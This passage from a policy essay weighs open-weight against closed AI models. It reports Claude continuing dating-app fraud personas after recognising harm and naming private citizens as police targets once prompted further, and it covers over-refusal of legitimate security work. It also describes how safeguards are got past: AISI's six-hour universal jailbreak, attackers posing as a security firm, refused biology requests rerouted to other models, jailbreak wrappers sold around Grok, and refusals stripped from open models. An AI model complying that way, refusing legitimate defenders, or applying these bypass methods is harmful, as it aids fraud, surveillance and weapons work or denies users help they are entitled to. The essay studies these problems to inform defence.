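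Another defender had the same trouble as Hugging Face. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused security requests from the author's team, including one to scan a program called OpenWorker.

Safeguards can block more defenders than attackers because most security work is legitimate. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests about cyberattacks, of which 10 are malicious, and its safeguards block 90% of the malicious requests and 20% of the rest. They would block 9 malicious requests and 198 legitimate ones. That could still be worthwhile if the 9 would have led to serious damage. But if the attackers can get the same help from an open model, the safeguards hinder defenders without preventing any attacks.

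Defenders can switch to open models too, as Hugging Face did, but Hugging Face had the hardware and skill to run a large model during an emergency. A hospital or small business might have neither. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* quotes Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and researcher at King's College London, who says that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers can still get capable models "creates an asymmetric disadvantage".

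Removing the safeguards would help attackers as well as defenders. So would trusting everyone who claims to do security work, because attackers also pose as defenders, as they did in the espionage campaign that used Claude. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was no argument against safety measures on hosted models, and it advised defenders to test a capable model they can run themselves before they need it. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which suggests that a developer can make its safeguards hinder defenders less by checking who the user is, while keeping the weights private.

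### The letter of July 2026

Eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure, technology companies published the letter that Amodei answered. It had 25 signatories that day (Lichtenberg, 2026), and PPC Land later counted 77. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that it had 235 by 2 August and that Microsoft shepherded the effort.

In its letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), Microsoft accepts that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that altered versions are hard to trace, but it still rejects a ban. It argues that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect and simulate attacks, and that open models let many teams find and repair weaknesses. It adds that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. It asks policymakers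 to expand access to computing power for researchers and start-ups, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

Much of the letter is about business, including lower costs, more competition and freedom from dependence on one supplier. It bases its claim that openness improves security largely on a comparison with open-source software. The comparison is limited because a programmer can read source code, find a mistake and send users a correction, but nobody can read a model's billions of parameters in the same way, and a malicious user has no reason to install a safer version. The letter's only example of defenders needing comparable models is cybersecurity, so it doesn't answer Amodei's objection about biology.

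The warning about single points of failure has better support, since OpenAI's closed models had just broken into another company. Axios notes that supporters of open weights have commercial interests too. Nvidia, for example, benefits when more models create demand for its chips. OpenAI and Google still offer mostly closed models, so their signatures are weak evidence that they would publish their strongest ones.

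### Howard on concentrated power

The worry about dependence on a few companies predates the letter. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, responded to a proposal for safety standards and licences for the most advanced models. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, just as nobody can make a computer that is impossible to misuse. A regulator who insists on such a guarantee therefore has to keep the full model from the public and allow only a narrow service.

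Howard objects that people with the full model will have far more power than people who can only use the service. If AI becomes very powerful, anyone who wants money or influence will try to get the weights. Some will use theft, bribery or blackmail, and others will train their own model, which he thought would cost about $100 million. The companies that already have full access can also use their models to build better ones, which widens the gap.

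He also says that controlling the spread of models is impossible because digital files are easy to copy. This seems to conflict with his fear of concentrated power, since power cannot stay concentrated if everyone gets a copy. His argument makes more sense if restriction stops only some people. A government or a large company can pay for a model, and a criminal group can steal one, while people who obey the rules and have little money go without.

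Howard considers malicious use by the developer itself, or by an official who gains control of it. The argument for restriction usually concerns outsiders who want a developer's model to help them do harm. Refusals do not stop the developer or such an official, and publishing the weights gives other people some means of resisting them.

He would regulate harmful uses and protect dangerous equipment instead. If a DNA printer could produce a deadly virus, for example, securing all such printers would be a big job, but smaller and less invasive than controlling the world's computers. That may be right where a few machines are essential to the crime. His other remedy, legal liability, works less well against someone who expects to die in the attack or doesn't care about punishment. His hope that the well-meaning majority will protect everyone also depends on defence keeping pace, which Amodei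 disputes in biology.

### One premise, opposite policies

Some of the people most afraid of open models agree with Howard that controls on closed models achieve little once open alternatives exist. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay from February 2026, examines the defences Amodei proposes: training a model to refuse, screening its output and denying access to bad actors. All of them depend on the bad actor not having the weights. According to the essay, however well Anthropic protects Claude, that does nothing about someone running an open model on private hardware.

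One can argue from this premise either for extending control to every developer in the world or for abandoning it and giving defenders the best models available. Howard and the letter's signatories lean towards openness. The essay's author considers global regulation, but does not support regulating open models today and calls open-source software an important public good. The author fears that worldwide surveillance may be the only effective defence, and wants people to look for alternatives while there is time.

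The choice between these policies depends on two further judgements. Openness appeals to people who think defenders with the same models can keep up with attackers. People who doubt this may favour wider control if they believe governments could make all developers comply. Someone who doubts both has no good policy left, which is roughly where the essay's argument leads.

In an exchange quoted in the essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, rejects the premise. He suggests that a small laboratory might publish a model in 2028 that matches the best of early 2027. By then, he expects, far stronger closed systems working with governments would probably discover any terrorist group that used it to build a biological weapon. The essay replies that this would take surveillance on a scale no country could impose alone, and that models are already beginning to help with biological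 weapons while the systems meant to protect everyone do not exist.

### When an open model is good enough

The premise is also too broad, because switching to an open model helps an attacker only if that model can do the job. Models that run on a laptop have for years been good enough to make fake sexual images, but very few open models are good enough for attacks on well-protected software.

Anthropic tested this with tasks that required models to build working attacks on Google Chrome, and Tom's Hardware reported the results. The open GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 runs (12%), and the closed Mythos in 56 (14%). In a harder test, which required full control over the order in which a program runs its instructions, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%. Two other popular open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such comparisons,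 but if the figures are right, an attacker whom Mythos refused to help attack Chrome could have made progress with GLM-5.3 but not with the other two.

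## Whether aligned closed models stop malicious users, and which models those users choose

An attacker has a reason to try GLM-5.3 if Mythos keeps refusing to help. But if the attacker can get past Mythos's safeguards with a few hours of work, they don't need a substitute, and the restriction has delayed them by only those hours. Tests by experts show how much effort it takes to get past safeguards. Records of actual misuse show how well refusals stop determined users, and which models those users go to when they have a choice.

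### Six hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a red team that attacks models to find their weaknesses and reports them to the developers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of testing. The testers found vulnerabilities in every system they tried, but the work had become much harder. For some kinds of malicious request, defeating one model's safeguards took about 40 times as much expert effort as defeating those of a model released six months earlier. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours.

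The improvement is uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from AISI's red team, the speaker reports that the team needed about five hours to get answers from a model in a narrow area of biological misuse, but only about ten minutes to get the same model to answer other harmful requests. The speaker attributes the gains to effort and investment, for instance in classifiers (separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs), rather than to greater capability. A strong closed model can therefore still have weak refusals in any area where its developer hasn't invested in better ones.

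Cybersecurity was one of the better-defended areas in 2026, but AISI still developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, meaning one that works on a whole class of requests. This took six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including scenarios in which the model acted as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version held. *Inside the british lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article carried by The Star, also gives six hours for what seems to be the same test.

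GPT-5.6 fared similarly. Penligent, a security company that summarised OpenAI's safety documentation, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long agent tasks such as finding software flaws, and did not seem to reduce the model's skill. OpenAI fixed the attacks AISI had reported, but AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

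A universal jailbreak is especially useful to someone running an agent. In the earlier 50-step example, the model refused 5% of requests, and a universal jailbreak brings that rate close to zero for all 50 steps at once. A group of experts that spends six hours finding the jailbreak can then work almost as if it had an unaligned model. Those six hours add 5% to a project of three 40-hour weeks.

This comparison overstates what most attackers can do. AISI's testers are professionals, and an amateur might need weeks to do what they do in an afternoon, or might never manage it. The testers also share their findings with the developers, who presumably don't close their accounts partway through, as they might a criminal's. But an amateur can pay to use a jailbreak someone else maintains, as the customers of at least one criminal service do.

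### Refusals during long projects

Refusal rates during real projects are harder to measure because users adapt. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

In one case, an Iranian user with free accounts was building malware and fake login pages to spy on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of the user's openly malicious requests. A project that depended on 50 such requests would have had almost no chance of succeeding. But the user needed few of them, because most of the work looked like ordinary web development when Claude saw it a piece at a time. The safeguards worked less consistently on those pieces, and the user obtained a Windows program that recorded keystrokes, took screenshots and extracted saved passwords.

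Refusals in the other cases also depended on how much of the purpose was visible:

- Two units linked to Iranian security agencies asked Claude to profile people and to write propaganda, and it refused the explicit requests. It helped with many of the surveillance tools the units wanted.
- A user whom Anthropic links to Chinese state security asked for a report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused, then gave way on further prompting and named ten private citizens as targets for police "control".
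- A cell of weapons engineers in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software. The safeguards blocked many requests but not all of them. The engineers test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and were back within hours to ask Claude what had gone wrong.

A Chinese app studio met almost no resistance when it used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. These personas talked with at least 25,000 real users in two weeks of April 2026, and Claude stayed in character in effectively every exchange that Anthropic sampled. The instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. In a small number of exchanges, including some with users who had disclosed serious illness or distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued.

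Those few exchanges are alignment failures in the ordinary sense, and better training might prevent them. In the rest, the model had little chance of detecting the harm, and monitoring across many conversations was more likely to reveal it.

### GTG-1002 and its successors

The best-known case of an agent doing most of an attack is the espionage campaign mentioned earlier, in which attackers told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic disclosed the campaign as GTG-1002 in November 2025. According to AI CERTs, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps and chained decisions across 13 categories of attacker behaviour. Some researchers urge caution about the claim because few outsiders have been able to check it.

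Claude's refusals did not stop the group. Anthropic says it noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and stopped it by tracing and closing the accounts over about ten days. By then the group had tried to get into roughly thirty organisations and had succeeded with a few.

Anthropic says in its September 2026 report that every class of attacker it investigated now uses this method, from state services to lone individuals, and that anyone can download frameworks that supply much of the necessary scaffolding. Several of these attackers used stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use somebody's paid account. One French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations using only stolen keys, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. People linked to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks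 to attack others.

A ban that comes after three weeks is too late for the early victims. One of the ShinyHunters intrusions went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Attackers who use a stolen key are also harder to find, because their activity appears under the name of the key's rightful owner. Closing an account doesn't take back what the user has made with the model. The engineers in Yemen, for example, had already built a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude.

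Anthropic found no malicious activity of this kind on its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards against hacking. The one misuse case involving them was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. This is weak evidence about refusals for Mythos, because the general public cannot use it. The lack of cases on Fable is better evidence, although it depends on Anthropic's ability to detect misuse by people who have learned to hide it.

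### Five cases in biology

The same report contains the biological-weapons disclosure mentioned earlier. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic says it cannot assert that they intended harm (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*). Intent is hard to judge because the same research can lead to a vaccine or to a more dangerous virus. The table shows what Claude contributed and what hindered them.

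| Work | Claude's part | What the biology safeguards did | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread better and evade immunity | None on the application; later, editing of research papers | Blocked every request tied to the application | Banned the accounts in May 2026; the operator returned within days |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Weeks of help with planning, data analysis and writing, all from weak models | Kept the user off the stronger models | Found the case in May 2026 and banned the user |
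| Grant application on how poxviruses evade immunity | Claude Opus 5 drafted all of it in about an hour | Allowed it, since the project focused on weakening the virus | Banned the account after detecting it |
| Catalogue of venom toxins, with software to optimise them | Helped to build both | Allowed nearly all of it, by design | Banned the account in May 2026 for evading regional limits |
| Redesign of toxins for a national programme | Helped with the research and wrote deliberately vague progress reports | Allowed nearly all of it, by design | Banned the account in May 2026 for evading regional limits |

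The bird flu case went roughly as supporters of restriction would predict. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but the classifiers on the better models pushed the work down to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these gave limited help, mainly clerical assistance with data analysis and study design, and much less than a stronger model would have given. (It is grading its own safeguards here, and nobody outside the company has published a check.)

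The chikungunya case is less encouraging because a developer substituted other models for Claude. The request came through the developer's platform, which served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The developer knew that refusals annoyed these customers and built a fallback that sent refused requests to a competitor's model. After the bans, the developer made the system send biology requests to more permissive models from the start, and added a test that failed if a forbidden request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of that code, which the developer had described to it as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic doesn't say whether the permissive models were open or closed, which matters for policy. If they were closed, the problem was another company's weaker safeguards, and withholding weights would not have prevented it.

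In the two toxin cases, bans under a geographic rule ended the work. Anthropic's classifier had let the users through because it aims to keep novices away from known biological weapons, and these were experts working on new compounds. Supporters of restriction can fairly cite the bans, since only a closed service can enforce such a rule, but the bans did not depend on the model's values. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably judge intent in such technical work, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is to check who the users are and admit those it trusts.

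Refusals work better against people who announce what they want. In the same week, Google reported that someone had tried to get its Gemini model to produce a complete guide to making weaponised biological agents, according to Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026). Anthropic regards such openness as a sign of an unsophisticated user. That fits the argument that safeguards matter most for offenders with little skill, but it also means that the attempts that are easiest to block tend to come from the people least able to carry them out.

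### What criminal services run on

Offenders who want no refusals have plenty of open models to choose from. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the first systematic study of unaligned open models, which the researchers call uncensored. Hugging Face hosted about 700,000 language models in mid-2024, too many to install and test, so they traced which other models and training datasets 17,104 of them were built from. Starting from 1,218 models they had already labelled as uncensored, they used these links to infer which others were. They identified 11,598 and tested a random sample of 84, all of which turned out to be uncensored. This suggests that fewer than about 4% of the identifications are wrong.

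Twenty-five of the models had more than a million downloads each, but downloads don't measure criminal use. The most popular model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had over 19 million. It is a general-purpose model that came without moderation, and many people had ordinary reasons to use it.

Lin and colleagues also examined 188 web applications listed in public directories of AI tools and found that 52 ran on uncensored models. These mostly offered erotic role-play and unfiltered chat, along with some help with hacking and malicious code. The team found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums, including posts in which experienced users taught newcomers to build cheap alternatives to WormGPT and FraudGPT. So criminals do use open models and teach others to use them. But 32 listings is few, and much of the activity in the study involves sexual content, which a small model can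 produce.

Kriminal, a newer service that sells answers with "no filters" for $12.99 to $99 a month, relies mainly on a closed model. *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* (ThreatDown, August 2026) describes a list of suppliers that the security company found in the code the site sends to visitors' browsers. The list contradicts Kriminal's claim, made on a cybercrime network, that it isn't a jailbreak wrapped around somebody else's model. The main engine for all chats and agents is xAI's Grok, and two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3, handle specialist jobs. The site also offers Claude for long documents, though the code doesn't show how the operators get access to it.

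When ThreatDown asked Kriminal's default model what it was, the reply was Grok 4, but the code lists versions of Grok 3. ThreatDown treats such answers as suggestive only, since operators can make a service report anything. The code is stronger evidence. It also explains how an unskilled buyer can benefit from hours of expert work, since the operators maintain the jailbreak and the customer pays about as much as for a film subscription. xAI can cut the operators off, which it could not do if they ran an open model on their own machines. However, ThreatDown warns that each supplier sees only its own part of the business.

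Other sellers offer access to the models directly, without a wrapper. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) reports that researchers at Okta, a company that manages logins, found more than half a dozen advertisements for illegal access to AI models. One of the services offers several recent versions of Claude, and its operator can read everything customers type. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* reports that data stolen from 5,871 infected computers and released on Telegram in August 2026 contained thousands of valid login tokens for technology and AI companies, and dozens of working API keys.

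### Why pay for what others give away?

It would be odd to pay for a jailbroken Grok, or to let a stranger read one's criminal plans in exchange for cheap access to Claude, if unaligned open models worked as well. The behavior of these buyers and thieves therefore suggests that free open models are not full substitutes, at least for them. But an offender may prefer a closed model for reasons unrelated to its capability.

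Convenience is the obvious explanation. Kriminal's customers log in to a website and don't have to install anything. This could completely explain their choice, since they might not know or care which model answers them. It explains less about the operators' choice, because they already reach Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many models. They could have used open models for everything this way, without buying hardware or finding a new supplier. They still made Grok their main model, which suggests they thought it was better, or at least better value. This doesn't show that they would prefer Grok to the best open models of 2026, because the two open models on their list both date from late 2024.

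Cost matters more to people who would otherwise run a model themselves. A strong open model needs expensive machines, while a thief with a stolen API key uses computers that the victim pays for. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes sellers who offer shared or brokered access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to criminals with few resources. These criminals may choose closed models simply because they are cheaper. The hacktivist who spent a month on stolen Claude keys might have been equally happy with keys for a company that hosts open models.

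Users may also stay with closed models out of habit. The bird flu researcher kept using Claude for weeks, even though the classifiers had removed its advantage. Sonnet 4 was a year old by May 2026, and AISI's trends report had put open models four to eight months behind closed ones. So there was probably a free open model that was at least as capable in general and that the researcher could have used without disguising their location. Familiarity or convenience seems a likelier reason for staying than capability, and if that was enough to keep this user on a weak model, it may also keep others on stronger closed models.

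A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude, but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model and stole their logins. The customers believed they were buying Claude and may not have noticed the difference, so their choice is also weak evidence that Claude is irreplaceable.

Much criminal work doesn't need a leading model. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) finds that offenders mostly use AI to speed up routine tasks such as drafting phishing messages, and have not embraced fully autonomous hacking the way people expected. Someone who uses Claude to write a phishing email probably didn't choose it for its capability.

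The best evidence that capability matters comes from a Russian-speaking criminal group that Anthropic tracks as GTG-50020. The group broke into an AI company's testing system, stole working keys for several providers, and then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. Its stated goal was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It wanted a better model than the ones it had. Convenience and savings don't explain that goal, because the stolen keys already gave the group easy, free access to other models, and habit doesn't explain it because the model was unreleased. The group tried more than a dozen ways to reach the model and all of them failed, so in this case restriction kept a strong model from people who were determined to get it.

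Some users combine closed and open models. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for the state intelligence service, which then ran it entirely on local models. A Chinese military researcher connected a self-hosted model to targeting software that Claude had helped to write. In the Malian case, the closed model did the difficult engineering, so restricting such models can slow similar projects at the design stage. Once the system is running, it no longer needs the closed model, and Anthropic says that its ban had no effect on the deployed Malian platform.

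### The users nobody sees

All of this evidence omits misuse of models that run on private hardware, because nobody monitors those models as Anthropic monitors Claude. If 1,000 offenders use closed services and the companies catch one in five, their reports will describe 200 cases on closed models and none on private open ones, whether 100 or 10,000 offenders are using those. The reports therefore can't be used to estimate the share of offenders who prefer closed models.

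A larger sample doesn't help, because it still includes only people Anthropic caught. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common use was making offensive tools such as malware, which 67.3% of the accounts did, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Careful users are probably underrepresented, even among people who misused Claude. The September cases are more selective still, because Anthropic chose them for being notable or new.

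Evidence from outside the providers also overrepresents hosted models, but for a different reason. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on prompt logs that criminals left behind on computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. The researchers did not need any AI company's cooperation, but they found these users because cloud-based tools leave such logs. Evidence from the trade in stolen access has the same bias, because an open model on somebody's own machine has no account to steal or resell. A market in keys and logins will therefore show demand for hosted services however many people run models at home. Lin and colleagues' work has the opposite bias, since they set out to find uncensored open models.

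The gap also makes it hard to tell whether a refusal stopped someone or only briefly delayed them. A person whom Claude turns away may give up or may download an open model, and in both cases Anthropic sees only that the requests stop. It learned that virology requests were being rerouted only because the platform's developer was using Claude to write the code, and it learned about the local models in Mali and China only because the people running them were also its customers.

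## How easily open models lose their safeguards

Developers train many open models to refuse to help with crimes, but undoing that training now takes minutes. Some newer safeguards last longer because they try to prevent a model from learning dangerous skills at all.

### Why refusals come off so easily

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word across trillions of words of text. Refusal training, which comes afterwards and is far shorter, teaches the model to decline certain requests but leaves its knowledge of chemistry or programming in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues, who describe the effect of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" over abilities that hardly change. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the same word for safety training.

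Someone who wants an open model to answer questions about poisons therefore only has to change how it responds, which is much easier than teaching it toxicology. When OpenAI retrained gpt-oss, for example, the model lost its refusals but kept its abilities. Filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs are even easier to remove, because they are separate programs that the user can choose not to run.

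*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that retraining a model on ordinary, harmless data can also accidentally weaken the safety training behind its refusals. It cites evidence that the gap between what a model will do with and without its safeguards widens as models grow, so losing refusals exposes more dangerous ability in a stronger model.

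### What 6,000 altered models amount to

In May 2026 Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models that people had altered with one recent technique to stop them refusing requests, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. The same month, the Financial Times used publicly available software to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The software's developer claimed that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its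 release.

The speed is hard to dispute because a newspaper reproduced it, but the counts are weaker evidence. The tenfold rise covers a single technique, and Lin and colleagues had already found nearly twice as many uncensored models of all kinds in Hugging Face's mid-2024 collection. Part of the rise may come from people switching to an easier method. Each upload also counts separately, so the total rises by ten if ten people alter the same model or one person uploads it in ten sizes. Many of these models are small, and small models give poor help with difficult projects even when they don't refuse.

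Many people also have harmless reasons to want a model that never refuses. WXXI News mentions cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks, but also a few cases involving extremists and fraudsters. Nobody can work out how much of the use is harmless, since these models run on private computers.

But a single altered copy can serve a very large number of people. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary users don't need the skill to alter a model if a professional team does it and publishes the result. If an expert spent 40 hours altering a model and 10,000 people downloaded it, that would be about 14 seconds of expert work per user. Making the safeguards ten times harder to remove would barely affect those users, as long as one capable person still thought removing them was worthwhile.

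Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told WXXI News that anyone with a $400 laptop could run an altered model. The largest models still need expensive machines, but hosted services let people use them without owning one. In September 2026, SC Media reported that a company had begun selling access to altered open models, including GLM-5.3, through a website and an API. The company says it wants to help defenders imitate attackers, and some security firms find such models useful for that.

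Like other hosts, the company could monitor its customers. It was working on measures against violence but had not yet introduced robust identity checks.

### Leaving the dangerous material out

If safety training teaches a model to refuse but leaves its dangerous knowledge intact, a developer can instead try to keep the model from learning that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on a filtered version of it. The filter searched each document for terms associated with biological threats and flagged those with two or more. More than 90% of documents had fewer and were kept. In one version, a small classifier then checked some of the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total in the main stage of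 training and 9% in the final stage. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The researchers tested the models with questions on weapons-related biology that is not dangerous in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so they removed the questions that models could guess from the options alone. In a harder version, where the model could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance, though their general knowledge did not decline.

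To simulate an attack, O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the filtered models on the kind of text they had withheld. The filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as long as the best protections applied after pretraining. Retraining on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid the other protections but had no effect on the filtered models.

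However, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that 10,000 steps of retraining cost an attacker less than $100 in computing power. O'Brien and colleagues accept that a few thousand more steps would add little to the cost, and suggest that the main obstacle may be getting suitable training material. The harmless test questions and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

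In their own experiment, Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict the building blocks of proteins much as a chatbot predicts words. The filtered models did worse on tasks involving viral proteins, while their performance on other proteins hardly changed. The researchers then retrained the models on the missing sequences, which are free to obtain. Performance recovered almost completely at every model size, with less than 0.5% as many tokens as pretraining had used. For the largest model, with three billion parameters, this cost between $47 and $79.

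Recovery cost more in larger models, so the cost might become a serious obstacle for much larger ones. The tests also measured skill with viral proteins, which falls short of the ability to make a weapon. But Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary. For most viral sequences, controlling access to the data would mean restricting what is already public. Laboratory know-how that experts have never written down may be better protected.

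Filtering also fails when somebody supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily after reading a short scientific abstract, and the filtered models did well once they had the abstract. An agent with a search tool can fetch such passages. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search tool, so the model adds little. Their argument is weaker if the person can't understand what the search finds. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a model without knowledge of a field may also be worse at searching it, as human novices are, but they know of no direct test in large models.

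Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, stopped the models from using the abstracts. But no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied information.

Filtering training data also cannot make a model value-aligned. Removing toxic text has sometimes produced models that were easier to prompt into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or compliance, which don't depend on particular facts. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that a model trained without dangerous material may not recognise malicious use.

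### Training against later tampering

Another approach is to train a model so that its safeguards survive retraining, but the results have been poor. In August 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* said that retraining on a few dozen examples could undo existing methods in minutes. Casper and colleagues found that the inventors of these defences often report that they withstand thousands of examples, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, even the best last only several hundred training steps.

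Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, 2026) tried moving the defence into pretraining. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed medical documents from the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that trained the model to be worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to make the model predict such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

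For the smallest model, with 113 million parameters, an attacker needed about three times as much text to undo the protection as for a model protected only by filtering. For the largest, with about a billion parameters, the attacker needed 20 times as much. A popular method applied after pretraining raised the amount of text needed by less than 50%. The model's knowledge of biology, the closest subject it was meant to retain, declined only slightly more than under filtering alone.

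Yet 20 times as much data was still only about two million tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of the model's pretraining data and a tiny amount for anyone who can retrain a model at all. The method's advantage grew with model size, which is its best feature, but nobody can safely extend that trend from a billion parameters to the far larger models that people worry about.

Calling a model "resistant" means little without a description of the test. Filtering alone failed after about 100,000 tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, while O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted for up to 300 million. The two experiments differed in nearly everything, including the subject, the size of the models and the definition of success. *TamperBench* (2026) criticizes the use of different attacks and measures across the field. It proposes a common set of tests and applies them to 21 open models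 under nine kinds of tampering.

### What hosting platforms can do

Tse and colleagues see the websites that distribute and run models as the main remaining place to control access once the weights are public. These sites can remove models built for harm or ask people to identify themselves before downloading a model. The evidence consists of rules and reported lapses rather than experiments, so it is unknown how many people a takedown would deter.

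Hosting platforms' rules allow some material that can be misused. GitHub, which hosts software, told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows code that could be used to develop malware, because such code has educational value and helps defenders. Hugging Face can limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes, but a model that has merely lost its refusals is harder to classify because it will help both security researchers and criminals. The rules are also difficult to enforce. Casper and colleagues say that platforms hosting huge numbers of models struggle to find the ones that break their policies. According to Tse and colleagues, restrictions on use also tend to get lost when somebody alters a model and uploads it again.

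The UK AI Security Institute argues that stopping downloads can still slow a model's spread. This should work better against casual users, who give up if they don't find the model in the obvious place, than against people who know where else to look. The developer of the software used in the Financial Times test is already working to keep the software available if platforms remove altered models.

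Developers can also control when they release a model's weights. Z.ai, which helped write Tse and colleagues' framework, let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then opened access through its own service, and published the weights last. This gave defenders a head start, but it didn't preserve the model's refusals once the weights were public, as the hosted service selling an altered GLM-5.3 shows.

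### Ignorant in one field, useful in others

These measures might still let developers publish models that are poor substitutes for closed ones in biology but remain useful for other work. The strongest evidence that this is possible comes from Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They again used medicine as the stand-in, and removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data rather than whole documents. At 1.8 billion parameters, their filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the filtered model did as well as an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power.

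The filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects, and the effect grew with model size. It was also easier to train to refuse medical questions than an unfiltered model, which eases Ethayarajh's worry somewhat. (Those refusals would presumably come off like any others.)

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data would hinder a novice who wanted to make a biological weapon more than it would hinder a virologist, who can find the missing data and judge whether retraining has worked. But one expert can restore the knowledge and share the retrained model, and people can keep using older open models trained on unfiltered data.

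Leaving sensitive knowledge out of a model also affects honest users. A model that knows nothing about viruses is of little use to a vaccine laboratory. Maiwald and colleagues describe a possible solution, which is to train the model so that the sensitive knowledge stays in a small part of it. The developer can then remove that part from the public version and offer the complete model to trusted users. Researchers have so far shown this only with small models.

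### Why hacking is harder to leave out

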